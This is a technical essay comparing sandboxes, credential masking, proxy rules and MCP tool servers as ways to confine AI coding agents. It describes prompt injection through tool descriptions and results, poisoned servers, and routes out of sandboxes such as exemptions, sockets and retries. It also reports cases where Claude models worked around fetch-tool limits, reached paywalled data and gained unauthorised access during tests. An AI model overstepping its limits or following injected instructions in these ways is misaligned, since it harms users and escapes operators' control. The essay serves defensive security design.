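Some agents can write their own tools or start other agents, and each addition might bring new access. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime in which adding a tool gives an agent no new rights over existing files or services. To act on a resource, the agent needs a suitable capability, which a person's approval can't replace, and the action must also fall within any limit the operator has set for the task.

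Agent libOS also ensures that restoring an agent from a snapshot doesn't bring back rights that an operator has revoked since the snapshot was saved. In the main tests, the runtime completed all 33 tasks with no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals. However, it isn't a kernel-level sandbox, and a local MCP server that it uses still runs as an ordinary program under the host's account.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more radical change to the operating system. Before an agent starts, it must submit a manifest of the documents, network domains, tools and outputs it needs. The system then generates an interface containing only those operations. If the manifest doesn't mention the network, the agent has no network functions to call. The agent also can't start programs or open raw connections directly. Instead, it calls operations such as `FetchJSON` or `SendMessage`,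 and a gateway outside the agent's environment carries them out and holds the credentials.

A manifest could allow compilation and testing as operations, but the agent could not launch arbitrary programs as it can in a shell. AgenticOS would therefore bring back many of the limits of a tool catalogue for a coding agent. Its designers also have to prevent the agent from regaining general access by combining permitted operations.

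#### Checking the agent's code before it runs

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) enforces capabilities through the Scala programming language. When a program reaches a gap for the model to fill, the model writes Scala code for it. The compiler checks this code as if a programmer had written it at that point, so the code can use only the variables and functions available there.

Capture checking, an optional Scala feature, also tracks capabilities. A file or network connection becomes a value that code must hold to use it, and a function's type shows which of these values it needs. If the surrounding program provides a capability for one log file and none for the network, the model can write code that reads the log, but code that contacts a server won't compile. A prompt injection may change what the model writes, but it can't add to the capabilities available to that code.

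The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, the model writes code that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program expects a number. The compiler rejects the code before the subtraction runs, and the model can use the error message to try again.

The compiler rejected 8.6 per cent of the code the model wrote on the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark. On τ²-bench, another benchmark, LACUNA solved 76 per cent of 392 tasks, about as many as a conventional agent. These figures measure how useful the agent is, not how well it resists attack. The guarantee covers only the Scala code. If the model can call a function that runs shell commands, the compiler cannot control the programs those commands start, so they need a sandbox.

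### CaMeL's labels on data

Controlling an agent's rights may not prevent the data theft that Willison's "lethal trifecta" describes, because the agent may legitimately need to both read private code and send email.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) presents CaMeL, which addresses this problem. The paper uses "capability" in a different sense, for a label on a piece of data that records where the data came from and who may receive it. The label doesn't give a process the right to do anything.

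Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and extracts the name and address. An interpreter runs the program and keeps a label on each piece of data as it passes between steps. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks whether the document's label permits that recipient. If someone has planted a different address in the notes, this check can stop the email even though the program is allowed to send email.

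In Agent libOS, a process can send data only if it has the right to send it and the data's labels permit the recipient. For some sensitive data, a person can approve a single release, which is valid only for that exact content and destination.

Labels are harder to use in a shell. CaMeL's interpreter can track data through a program it runs itself, but an ordinary compiler or script reads and rewrites files without preserving labels.

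### Who decides what a task needs?

In Hardy's example, the user chooses the output file, so it is clear which capability to supply. A request to fix a crash usually doesn't name any files, so the agent has to explore the project to find the relevant ones.

With PORTICO, whoever writes the contract decides what the agent may do, so mistakes in the contract lead to wrong permissions. When Santos-Grueiro removed the rule for the serialization file, the agent couldn't finish the task. When the contract wrongly allowed access to the packaging notes, PORTICO let the agent read them. Eight templates covered 70 of the test tasks, so people may not have to write every contract from scratch. But Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write or review, which could determine whether developers would use them.

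Claude Code's auto mode avoids this work by letting the agent propose the hosts and the classifier approve them. But the agent may make its proposal after reading hostile text, and if that text also makes the request look reasonable to the classifier, the attacker gets a connection. PORTICO is safer in this respect because a model's request can only activate a rule that is already in the contract. Writing such rules makes most sense for jobs that an agent repeats, such as a weekly dependency update, and least for an open-ended request that a developer types once.

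### What happens when a need appears midway?

A strict initial set of permissions often isn't enough for an agent, as PORTICO's low success rate without grants showed. Conventional programs have the same problem. Watson and colleagues sandboxed tcpdump, a tool that records network traffic, by adding two lines of code. tcpdump could then no longer look up hostnames, because a library it used didn't open its configuration file until the first lookup. They had to switch to a resolver that sends such requests to a separate service.

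FreeBSD now has a general mechanism for giving sandboxed programs access to new resources. Freeland (2025) explains in *Sandbox Your Program Using FreeBSD's Capsicum* that a program can connect to a helper service before it enters the sandbox and request resources from it later. The developer can restrict the service, for instance to looking up only the address of `freebsd.org`. Without such restrictions, the program can use everything the service offers.

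Unlike an ordinary program, an agent can read an error message and ask for the permission it lacks. Claude Code relies on this when the agent reruns a command with another host allowed. But the first attempt may have changed something before the connection failed, so rerunning the command is not always harmless. LACUNA avoids this risk when the compiler finds the problem, because the code has not yet started.

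### Can existing programs run unchanged?

Most of the programs a coding agent relies on were not written to use capabilities. Tools such as git, compilers and package managers open files by name, start other programs and connect to servers. Under Capsicum, many of these operations fail unless someone adapts the program. According to WASI's design principles, existing applications may not be directly compatible, and making them work is left to tools and libraries.

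The work needed to adapt a program varies greatly. Adapting gzip to Capsicum took 409 lines, about 16 per cent of its source code. The first version seemed to run faster than the original, but only because the new code did not pass on the user's chosen compression level. The Chromium browser needed only about 100 lines, because its developers had already split it into separate processes with limited access.

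Programs that only read one stream of data and write another are easier to adapt. Watson and colleagues discuss a shell that opens the files itself and starts each program in a sandbox with only the descriptors for those files, as in the second gzip command above. Such programs would need almost no changes. This suits a text filter, but a build system that discovers its files as it runs would still need broader access.

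A harness could get part of the benefit without changing any programs by creating a different sandbox for each command, which Seatbelt and bubblewrap already make possible. For example, it could run `npm install` with access to the registry and then run `npm test` with no network access and fewer writable directories. Claude Code's per-command host lists do part of this, although the programs within a command still share its access.

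## How can a confined agent use outside services?

A coding agent that opens pull requests or reads bug reports needs a credential, such as an access token, to log in to services outside its sandbox. The user usually wants to allow only some uses of that credential. A proxy outside the sandbox can keep the credential away from the agent, much as a remote tool server does. Limiting what the agent does with its access is harder, because an operating system doesn't distinguish reading an email from sending one.

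### The credential argument for tool servers

Reilly Wood, a programmer who often uses coding agents, accepts that an agent sometimes does better with a shell than with MCP. Programmers can also judge whether a command looks safe. Wood argues for MCP when agents work unattended on untrusted data. For example, when an alarm goes off, an agent might search the company's monitoring data for the cause. An outside provider holds the data, so the agent has to log in.

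An agent that uses the provider's command-line program needs a filesystem to hold the program and a sandbox to contain malicious code. The program also needs a credential, and Wood argues that an agent that can run arbitrary code "can almost certainly read those credentials". Hostile text in a log could then lead the agent to send the credential to an attacker, who could use it from anywhere until someone revoked it.

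With a remote tool server, the agent needs no filesystem, no shell and no credential of its own. The user gives the harness a web address and logs in. The engineer Kenton Varda, whom Willison quotes, says an agent could read a service's documentation and write its own login code, but he wants the harness to handle logins so that the agent doesn't have the token. The programmer jessitron (2025) says `curl` can't handle OAuth, the standard way for a user to authorise one application to act for them in another.

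Wood's argument works best for an agent without a shell, since an agent with one may reach the credential anyway. The harness has to send a token with each call to a remote server (Google's *MCP Tools Reference* gives an example), and it may store that token on the user's machine. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes MCP software that kept secrets as plain text in predictable places. The default sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex let commands read most of the disk, so they might not hide such a file.

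In a post about converting existing APIs into MCP tools, Wood also concedes that the advantage may not last, because developers might as well "cut out the middleman" if sandboxes make it easy and safe for an agent to call a service directly.

### Credential masking

Sandbox developers have responded by letting a program use a credential without holding it. SSH, which programmers use to log in to remote machines, has long offered a version of this. A background program called an SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents) keeps the user's private key and uses it to sign data for other programs. According to Docker's *Credentials* page, programs in a Docker sandbox can request signatures from the host's SSH agent but can't read or copy the key.

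Most web services instead expect a program to send a token with each request, so the program needs something to send. Claude Code can give it a placeholder, which Anthropic calls masking. Suppose a user keeps a GitHub token in the environment variable `GH_TOKEN`. The user marks the variable as masked and names `api.github.com` as the only host that may receive the real value. When the agent runs a `gh` command, the request goes through these steps:

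1. Claude Code starts `gh` in the sandbox with a placeholder in `GH_TOKEN`. If the agent prints the variable, it gets the placeholder, which is different in each session.
2. `gh` puts the placeholder where the token would normally go and sends the request to the proxy.
3. The proxy checks that `api.github.com` is an allowed domain.
4. The proxy decrypts the request. TLS, the encryption used by HTTPS, normally runs all the way from the program to the server. Here the proxy presents its own certificate for `api.github.com`, so the encrypted connection from `gh` ends at the proxy. This is called TLS termination.
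5. The proxy finds the placeholder, confirms that this host may receive the token, and substitutes the real value.
6. The proxy sends the request to GitHub over a new encrypted connection and passes the reply back to `gh`.

If a malicious installation script sends `GH_TOKEN` to an attacker's server, the attacker gets a useless string. This holds even if the user has allowed the attacker's domain, because that domain isn't on the token's own list of domains.

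Other products have similar systems. Codex's developers added one in May 2026, as Vaughan explains in *Codex CLI MITM Hooks* (2026). Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a version in which the command sends a request without a credential, and code outside the sandbox adds one. Docker's proxy also uses a placeholder, and can fetch the real credential from a password manager on demand.

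OpenAI recommends this arrangement to developers who run agents in their own environments, and calls the program that adds the secrets a credential broker. It warns that a secrets manager alone is not enough, because the agent's code can still read any secret copied from it into the environment. One key has to stay in the environment to connect it to OpenAI, but that key permits nothing else.

### Requirements and limits

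Masking in Claude Code depends on TLS termination, which is still experimental and off by default. If a user masks a token without turning on TLS termination, the placeholder reaches GitHub unchanged and the login fails, but the real token does not leak.

Programs also have to trust the proxy's certificate. devsandbox, another sandbox for development tools, sets five environment variables so that Node.js, Python, curl, git and others trust it. This doesn't work for programs that use certificate pinning, meaning they accept only particular certificates chosen in advance.

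On a Mac, `gh`, Google's `gcloud` and the infrastructure tool Terraform may fail to verify certificates inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic suggests running them outside the sandbox as one fix. They then have the user's full access and stored credentials, so masking no longer protects any credentials they use.

The list of hosts for each token is optional, but omitting it is risky because the proxy then replaces the placeholder with the real token in requests to any allowed domain. Claude Code ignores masking settings in a project's own files, since a hostile project could otherwise have the user's token sent to its author's server.

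Replacing a placeholder with the real key doesn't work for requests to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, because programs never send AWS their secret key. They use the key to calculate a signature over the contents of the request, and AWS repeats the calculation to check it. A signature made with a placeholder fails this check. Since version 2.1.221, Claude Code's proxy has recognised such requests by the placeholder for the access key's ID and signed them again with the real key. The user has to mask both the ID and the secret for this to work. The proxy can't re-sign streaming uploads or presigned URLs (links that carry their own signature), so those requests fail.

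When Claude Code masks a credential file, commands on Linux and WSL2 read a copy with a placeholder in it. On macOS, commands can't read the file at all, so a program that logs in with it doesn't work in the sandbox. A user can supply a pattern that marks which part of the file is secret, so that a program such as `gh` can still read its other settings. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux leaves the real file readable by default. A stricter option blocks the file instead, which is safer if the secret might be there in an unexpected form.

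### Masking doesn't limit how an agent uses its access

An agent that has read hostile instructions can't steal a masked GitHub token, but it can still use the token. If the token permits merging pull requests, the agent can send a request to merge one with the placeholder, and the proxy will supply the real token as usual. The request contains nothing to show GitHub that the user didn't want the merge.

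Masking still reduces the damage. The attacker can act only through the sandbox and only while the agent is running, and the user has no stolen token to replace afterwards. Masking protects less if the service lets a login create new keys, because the service would send them to the agent in an ordinary reply.

Tool servers have the same weakness. Pluto Security's *Vicious Circle* calls an MCP server "a credential with an API in front of it" and points out that a language model fills in every parameter based on text that a stranger may have written. Where masking works, therefore, hiding the credential is not in itself a reason to prefer a tool server. But a tool server can also restrict the agent to particular operations, which a sandbox needs some other way to do.

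### Reading a mailbox without sending from it

Suppose a company's customers report bugs to a Gmail address, and a developer wants the agent to read the reports while it fixes the code. The agent must not send anything. The mailbox contains private data and text written by strangers, so the ability to send email would complete Willison's "lethal trifecta".

Through Gmail's API, the agent could make either of these requests:

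```
GET  https://gmail.googleapis.com/gmail/v1/users/me/messages/MESSAGE_ID
POST https://gmail.googleapis.com/gmail/v1/users/me/messages/send
```

A GET request to Gmail's API can read a message, and a POST request can send one. Both go to `gmail.googleapis.com`, according to Keycard's *Gmail* guide, so a sandbox that filters by hostname can only allow both or block both. Masking the token doesn't change this, because the proxy would add the same token to each request. According to OpenAI, the permission profiles in Codex likewise cover files, domains and local sockets, and they don't apply to MCP servers, which have their own controls.

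The developer can have the limit enforced by Google, by the proxy or by a tool server.

#### A token that can only read

An application can ask Google for a token limited to particular scopes. Google describes the `gmail.readonly` scope as permission to view messages and settings, and it rejects the request if an agent tries to send an email with a token that has only this scope. Nylas' *OAuth scopes for email explained* points out that this check happens on the provider's servers, so it applies whatever the agent's code does. It would work even if the sandbox failed or someone stole the token, although a thief could still read the mail.

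The developer has little to build. According to Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server*, someone who connects only their own account can skip Google's review of the application. An application for other people needs extra verification because Google classifies `gmail.readonly` as a restricted scope.

The drawback is that only Google decides which scopes exist. For example, it offers one for viewing labels and headers without the message body, but none for writing drafts without also being able to send them, since `gmail.compose` allows both. Google's *Restricted Scopes* page puts any use of IMAP, SMTP or POP3, the standard mail protocols, under Gmail's broadest scope, which also allows sending and permanent deletion. An agent with a read-only token therefore has to use Gmail's own API instead of an ordinary command-line mail client.

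Scoped tokens usually fail because they grant too much access. The service may not offer a narrow enough scope, as with GitHub's `repo`, or the application may have requested more than it needs.

#### Rules at the proxy

A proxy that terminates TLS can check the method and path of each request as well as the host. According to OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy* notes, Codex's proxy can also replace the login details in a request. In outline, a rule for the mailbox could look like this:

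```
host:    gmail.googleapis.com
method:  GET
path:    starts with /gmail/v1/users/me/messages
login:   discard what the command sent, insert the real token
```

Once a host has a rule like this, Codex's proxy blocks any request to that host that doesn't match a rule, including the POST request that would send an email. If the developer forgets a rule, the agent can't make requests it needs to make, but it doesn't get any extra access.

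OpenAI supplies the proxy, but the developer has to write the rules and needs to know each service's API. The rules can express limits that the service doesn't offer as scopes, such as letting the agent write drafts but not send them. But Gmail sends a saved draft through a POST request to a path ending in `/drafts/send`, so a rule that allowed POST requests to every path starting with `/gmail/v1/users/me/drafts` would also allow sending.

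In spring 2026, Codex's rules could match a request's method, path, query and headers, but not its body. An email's recipient is in the body, so no rule could limit the agent to emailing colleagues. Some services put almost everything in the body. GitHub's GraphQL interface, which `gh` uses for much of its work, accepts both reads and changes as POST requests to a single path.

MCP is similar in that calls to search a mailbox and calls to send mail from it go to the same address. Under the July 2026 specification, a proxy could tell them apart by the tool name in the header, provided the server rejects calls whose header and body don't match. Cloudflare's handlers are programs, so a developer could also write one that reads the body, but that would involve writing a good part of a tool server.

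Codex has a simpler option, available both locally and in the cloud, that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. The developer doesn't need to learn each service's API, but the option works only if services never use those methods to change anything. It also blocks read requests that use POST.

#### A tool server that can only read

The developer could instead write a tool server that keeps the token and offers one tool for reading messages. This is the most flexible option because the server can enforce any rule the developer can program, such as returning only messages with a certain label or leaving out attachments. But someone has to write and maintain the server, and the agent can't do anything the developer didn't anticipate.

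Using someone else's server saves that work, but its owner can change what it offers. Google's *MCP Reference* from June 2026 lists ten Gmail tools, which could search, read, label and draft emails but not send them. In July, Timms (2026) described the omission as deliberate in *Gmail MCP Server*. By late November, the server at the same address had 30 tools, including `send_message`, `reply` and `forward`. An agent connected to it might then have been able to send email, even if its user had chosen the server because it couldn't.

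The token would probably not have stopped the agent from sending email, because every Gmail scope that covers drafts also covers sending. In June, only Google's list of tools limited the agent to writing drafts.

Google's server now also asks the harness to show the user an approval form before a sensitive action, such as sending an email. Harnesses that don't support these forms can use a separate address that offers only the features that work without them. According to OpenAI, Codex always asks for approval before it calls a tool that the server has labelled destructive, a label that shell commands don't have. Both checks depend on the user reading the request before approving it, so for unattended work it is safer to set the harness to allow only read-only tools listed by name. New tools then stay blocked until the user adds them.

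A server that offers only a few tools can also hold a token with broad permissions. Timms, whose company sells email software, reports that most community-written Gmail servers request `gmail.modify`, which covers reading and sending. Even if such a server offered only a reading tool, a flaw in the server could expose the token's other permissions.

#### Which limits each remedy can express

The table applies the three remedies to several limits a developer might want. The proxy column is for a proxy whose rules can't inspect request bodies.

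| Limit | Gmail token | Proxy rules | Tool server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read but don't send | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write drafts but don't send | No | Yes, if the rules separate the two paths | Yes |
| Read only messages with a certain label | No | No | Yes, if its developer programs the check |
| Send only to colleagues | No | No | Yes, if its developer programs the check |
| Restrict someone who has stolen the token | Yes | No | No |

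For the bug reports, the read-only token is the best choice. It needs the least work, and it prevents sending even if every other control fails. The developer can also mask the token so that an attacker can't use it to read the mailbox from elsewhere. The proxy and the tool server become more useful when the service doesn't offer a token with a suitable scope.

### Why a stricter sandbox would not help

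An operating system's kernel manages files, processes and connections. Whether an agent is sending an email or requesting one to read, the kernel handles a process writing encrypted data to a network connection. Paying an invoice and checking a bank balance may look just as similar. A stricter kernel policy can block the connection, but it can't allow one operation and refuse the other, because the kernel has no information that distinguishes them.

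Operating-system capabilities have the same limit. A program that holds a capability for a connection to `gmail.googleapis.com` can use it to read or send mail. A capability for only reading mail can exist only if someone who knows the service has defined what reading mail means. Google does this with its scopes, whoever writes a proxy rule does it with methods and paths, and a tool server's developer does it in code.

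The sandbox still helps enforce these limits. It closes other routes to the service and can hide the user's broader credentials, so the agent can't bypass the proxy or tool server.

A proxy that holds a credential and forwards only approved requests is much like a small tool server, except that the agent uses ordinary web requests instead of tool schemas. The single API tool that Bechard and colleagues tested, which had the platform's login built in, has almost the same design. Sean Lynch, a commenter Willison quotes, suggests that the ideal form of MCP may be "just an auth gateway for the API and nothing else". With such a gateway, developers would not have to write a schema for every operation, but they would still have to write rules for each service whose own tokens grant too much access.

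## What can still go wrong under each design?

A sandbox can work as configured and still let an agent ruin the project, plant code that runs later, or send private files to an approved website. Many sandboxes also cover less than their users assume. Tool servers avoid some of these problems but add others, because an attacker can put instructions in a tool's description or results, or exploit a flaw in the server.

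### Damage inside the workspace

An agent needs write access to the project, so it can delete or corrupt anything there. A user will soon notice a missing file, but may not spot a weakened test or a changed constant without reading the diff.

Committing work before the agent starts helps protect it, though less in Claude Code than in Codex. Codex's sandbox stops commands from changing the local git history, but in Claude Code a command that can commit can also delete branches. A copy on another server is safer, provided the agent's login can't overwrite it with a force push.

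File and network limits also don't stop a command from filling the disk or using up the machine's memory. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (Malik, Talasu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison by a team at Microsoft, lists this among seven risks of giving an agent a shell. Running the agent in a container or virtual machine with fixed memory and disk limits confines the problem to that environment.

### Code that runs later

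A sandbox limits a command while it runs, but the files the command writes stay on disk afterwards. Suppose hostile text leads an agent to add a line to the project's test script. The sandbox stops that line from reading the developer's keys or contacting the attacker's server when the agent runs the tests, but the line has the developer's full access when the developer later runs `npm test` in an ordinary terminal.

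For this reason, OpenAI tells users to treat changes to scripts, build steps and package manager hooks as sensitive. In Claude Code, a user can make the mistake without opening another terminal, because commands typed at its `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox.

A sandbox can't forbid all changes to build and test scripts, since a coding agent often has to edit them. It can protect files that other programs load automatically. Anthropic calls these protected paths, and Claude Code's list includes:

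- Claude Code's own configuration, such as its settings, hooks and custom commands. The list also covers `.mcp.json`, because a command that edited this file could add a tool server, which Claude Code would start outside the sandbox.
- Configuration for other programs, such as shell startup files, git's hooks and configuration, and the `.vscode` and `.idea` directories, where code editors keep project settings.
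- Files that would make git treat the workspace as a bare repository, which contains only git's own data. Git would then read its configuration from the workspace, and that configuration can name programs for git to run.

Users can't exempt a single path from this protection without turning off all file limits.

The protection sometimes interferes with ordinary work. For example, `git checkout` fails if the other branch has a different version of a file in `.claude/skills`, because git can't replace the file. Claude may then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox. If the user agrees, git installs whatever configuration that branch contains, so it makes sense to read those files first.

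Codex has a shorter list of protected directories. OpenAI advises users who write their own permission profile to base it on a built-in one, so that the list carries over. Users can also add directories, as in OpenAI's example, which makes `.devcontainer` read-only.

Neither product's list covers ordinary source files and scripts. A user who has let an agent read untrusted material should therefore review the agent's changes before running the project outside the sandbox, or keep running it inside.

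### Leaks through an approved host

A network allowlist controls which sites an agent can contact, but one site may serve many people. For example, `github.com` can host an attacker's repositories as well as the user's. By default, Claude Code's proxy filters by hostname alone, so it can't distinguish an upload to the project's repository from an upload to someone else's.

Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains such as `github.com` can let data leak. OpenAI notes that its domain rules don't determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy.

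The hostname check also relies on the program inside the sandbox to supply the hostname, and the default proxy doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic to confirm it. Anthropic warns that hostile code might use this to reach a server that isn't on the list.

Users who need stronger guarantees can connect their own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic. Claude Code's experimental TLS termination is meant to insert masked credentials and doesn't filter content, so it can't replace such a proxy. Claude Code's domain lists and approval prompts don't apply to traffic sent to the user's proxy, so that proxy has to do all the filtering.

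Codex's proxy rules can check the path of a request, which could limit an agent to one repository on a code-hosting site. But someone has to write and test such rules for every approved host. Limiting which files the agent can read is often easier, and it prevents the agent from leaking the rest.

### Gaps in coverage

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of transcripts from recent internal evaluations for signs that a model had escaped its sandbox. In evaluations run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, the search found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, but none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

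The evidence comes from one company's models and tooling, but it suggests that most users should check their settings before worrying about flaws in the kernel, which a process sandbox shares with the host.

#### Tools that the sandbox doesn't cover

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Denying those commands read access to a file doesn't stop the built-in Read tool from opening it, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't restrict the built-in WebFetch tool. The user needs matching permission rules for those tools.

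Those rules don't confine hooks and local tool servers once they are running, so a user who wants to confine everything has to run the whole program inside a sandbox.

Codex's web search is also separate from its command sandbox. By default, it takes results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces the agent's exposure to injected instructions, but users should still treat the results as untrusted. If a user starts Codex with `--yolo`, which turns off both the sandbox and approvals, web search switches to live results.

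#### Commands that leave the sandbox

In Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode, the model can rerun a failed command outside the sandbox without the user's approval. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` turns off these retries. A user who wants to keep them can instead add a rule that requires a prompt for each retry. This rule overrides a rule that allows the command.

Turning off retries doesn't help if a missing component kept the sandbox from starting, so the user should also set `failIfUnavailable`.

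In Codex, a user can turn off approval requests and leave the sandbox on, so the agent has to work within the sandbox's limits. Codex can also send approval requests to a second model for review. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

Users can also exempt commands from the sandbox in advance, sometimes because a tool doesn't work inside it. For example, most database drivers ignore the proxy, so a test script that needs a database can't connect. If the user adds the script to Claude Code's `excludedCommands` setting, it works but runs with the user's full access. If the script is in the workspace, the agent can edit it and then run the new version outside the sandbox.

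Anthropic suggests a rule that makes Claude Code ask before each run of the script, and tells the user to review the script when prompted. Keeping the script where the agent can't write would also help, although it might still load project files that the agent has changed.

If a tool needs only one more directory or host, allowing that access in the sandbox is safer than exempting the tool. Every sandboxed command gains the extra access, but none gains access to the rest of the machine. In Codex, rules can allow particular commands to run outside the sandbox, which OpenAI says is often a better fit than broadly expanding access. Such an exemption is reasonable for a simple, trusted program, but riskier for one that runs files from the workspace.

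In Claude Code, a project's settings can exempt commands from the sandbox too, so a user who clones a repository may get its author's exemptions. The normal permission checks still apply to exempted commands, but some modes and rules approve them without a prompt. Since version 2.1.285, Claude Code has ignored repository settings that loosen the sandbox if the user or an administrator has made the sandbox mandatory. Turning off retries through managed settings or the `--settings` option makes it mandatory, but turning them off in the user's ordinary settings file does not.

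#### Sockets that lead to other programs

A sandboxed command may reach programs outside the sandbox through Unix domain sockets. Anthropic warns that allowing the socket for Docker's background service effectively lets the command access the host.

Users have a reason to allow access to the Docker socket, because Docker commands don't work in Claude Code's sandbox. Exempting every Docker command from the sandbox gives the agent just as much access. Exempting only `docker compose` is still risky, because that command follows a workspace file that the agent may have written. A microVM with its own Docker service avoids the problem. On Linux, Claude Code blocks sockets like Docker's only if the user has installed the optional seccomp filter.

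Network connections within the machine can also let a command act outside the sandbox. On a Mac, Claude Code's `allowLocalBinding` setting lets commands connect to any service listening on the machine. Anthropic gives the example of a debugger that requires no login, which could act outside the sandbox on the command's behalf. Codex blocks sockets and local addresses by default, but users can allow individual ones by name.

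### Poisoned tools and flawed servers

MCP has weaknesses of its own. According to the US National Security Agency's May 2026 review, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the protocol spread faster than its security model developed. Authentication is optional, and many implementations leave it out.

#### Hostile descriptions and results

The model reads a tool's description to decide how to use it, so whoever writes the description can also give the model instructions. The NSA cites a demonstration in which a user had connected an agent to a trusted server for WhatsApp and to a malicious server. The malicious server's tool description led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. The user didn't have to ask for the malicious tool, because its description was already in the model's context.

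The malicious server also showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it after the second use, so reviewing a server once is not enough. The NSA notes that a server can often change its abilities or access without new approval from the user.

A harmless tool can also return hostile text, such as an issue written by a stranger. One agent may pass the text to another, which may then follow the instructions in it. The NSA recommends treating every result as untrusted, even from a vetted server, and filtering it before the next step. Filters can miss a well-disguised instruction, so limiting what the agent can do after reading one is also important.

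Two servers may also offer tools with the same name. Some clients can't specify which server a call is for, so a malicious server may receive a call meant for a trusted one. Connecting fewer servers reduces this risk.

#### Broad access and faulty code

A server with a narrow set of tools can still have a login with broad access. In the NSA's example, users of GitHub's server gave it access to all their repositories, private and public. An attacker could then have private code copied into a public repository using only the server's intended operations. A token that covers only the repository in question would prevent this, as would a read-only server.

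Servers can also contain ordinary programming errors. The NSA describes open-source servers that passed on a tool's parameters without checking them, which let attackers run arbitrary commands. It also cites a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, that let attackers run code on the machine. The developers fixed it in version 0.14.1. These examples, some of them from researchers' demonstrations, show that such attacks are possible, but not how common the flaws are.

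The NSA prefers local servers for private data because they reduce the chance of a leak. But a local server normally has the user's full access, so a flaw in it can expose the whole account. Tool servers therefore need much the same sandbox as a shell. The NSA advises confining each tool with operating-system features such as seccomp, blocking access to files and networks it doesn't need, and sending its outgoing traffic through a filtering proxy.

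The NSA also recommends choosing actively maintained projects, checking their code, and keeping a list of installed servers and their versions. Many popular servers no longer have active maintainers, so a newly discovered flaw may never be fixed.

#### Are the shell's risks harder to fix?

Malik and colleagues argue that the shell's risks are built into its design and that nobody can fix them without giving up the command line. They describe MCP's risks as operational, with documented remedies. But their comparison assumes unrestricted shell access on the host and a properly configured MCP server.

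A sandbox changes the first assumption because limits on reading files can largely prevent credential theft, the only shell risk that Malik and colleagues rate as highly likely. The NSA's findings cast doubt on the second assumption. The agency describes MCP's security as "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees".

The argument for per-tool servers is stronger for access to outside services, where a tool server can separate operations that a sandbox can't distinguish. On the local machine, both designs depend on careful configuration.

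### Models that work around restrictions

An agent can test its limits even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups the company's findings into four categories. In two, Claude worked around a restriction. It reached data that a website had put behind a token or a fee, and it used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. In the other two, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

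Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

A catalogue of narrow tools doesn't by itself keep an agent within its limits. Even with the fetch tool, a check that looks only at the text of a short link can miss the address it leads to. If a sandboxed command followed the link, it would have to make a new connection to that address, and the egress proxy would check the hostname again.

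The proxy would not help with the token or the fee if the user had allowed the website. The website has to enforce that kind of restriction itself.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but that limit existed only in the prompt because a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

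An instruction such as "don't touch the production database" is advisory in the same way. It may influence the model, but an agent with a working login can still reach the database. Withholding the login or blocking the connection enforces the limit regardless of the model's output.

Users should also test that an enforced limit works. For Claude Code, Anthropic recommends asking the agent to run commands that the sandbox should block, such as creating a file in the home directory. Typing the same command at the `!` prompt usually doesn't test the sandbox, because the command runs outside it. Codex users can test with the `codex sandbox` command, which on a Mac can also log what the sandbox blocked.

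### Threats and controls

The table assumes careful configuration. Both sandboxes have a short list of allowed hosts and no exemptions, and the shell sandbox also blocks access to credential files. The container or virtual machine holds the whole agent and mounts the project directly. The last column is for an agent with a few narrow tools and no shell, which can't run builds or tests unless one of its tools does that.

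| Threat | Sandbox around shell commands | Container or virtual machine around the agent | Narrow tool servers, no shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting files outside the workspace | Reduced: built-in file tools need their own rules | Stopped | Stopped if no tool can write there |
| Damaging the project | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced to the edits that the tools allow |
| Planting code that the user later runs | Reduced by protected paths | Untouched | Untouched if a tool can edit scripts |
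| A malicious package stealing the user's keys | Stopped for the files and variables it hides | Stopped for keys kept outside | Stopped if no tool installs packages |
| Leaking project files through an approved host | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced to what the tools can send |
| Misusing a service login | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced to the operations offered |
| Instructions hidden in a tool's description or result | Reduced: limits only the shell commands that follow | Reduced: limits everything the agent does locally | Reduced to what the other tools can do |
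| A flaw in a local tool server | Untouched | Reduced if the server is inside | Untouched |
| A flaw in the host's kernel | Untouched | Untouched by a container, reduced by a virtual machine | Reduced: the agent can't run its own code |
| Using up memory or disk space | Untouched | Stopped if the boundary has fixed limits | Reduced: depends on the tools |

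## Which design leaves a better record of what the agent did?

A log of MCP calls is usually the clearer record of what an agent asked an outside service to do. On the developer's own machine, a sandbox with logging can leave a fuller record, because it can log every program a command starts. In both designs, someone has to turn on logging and decide what to record.

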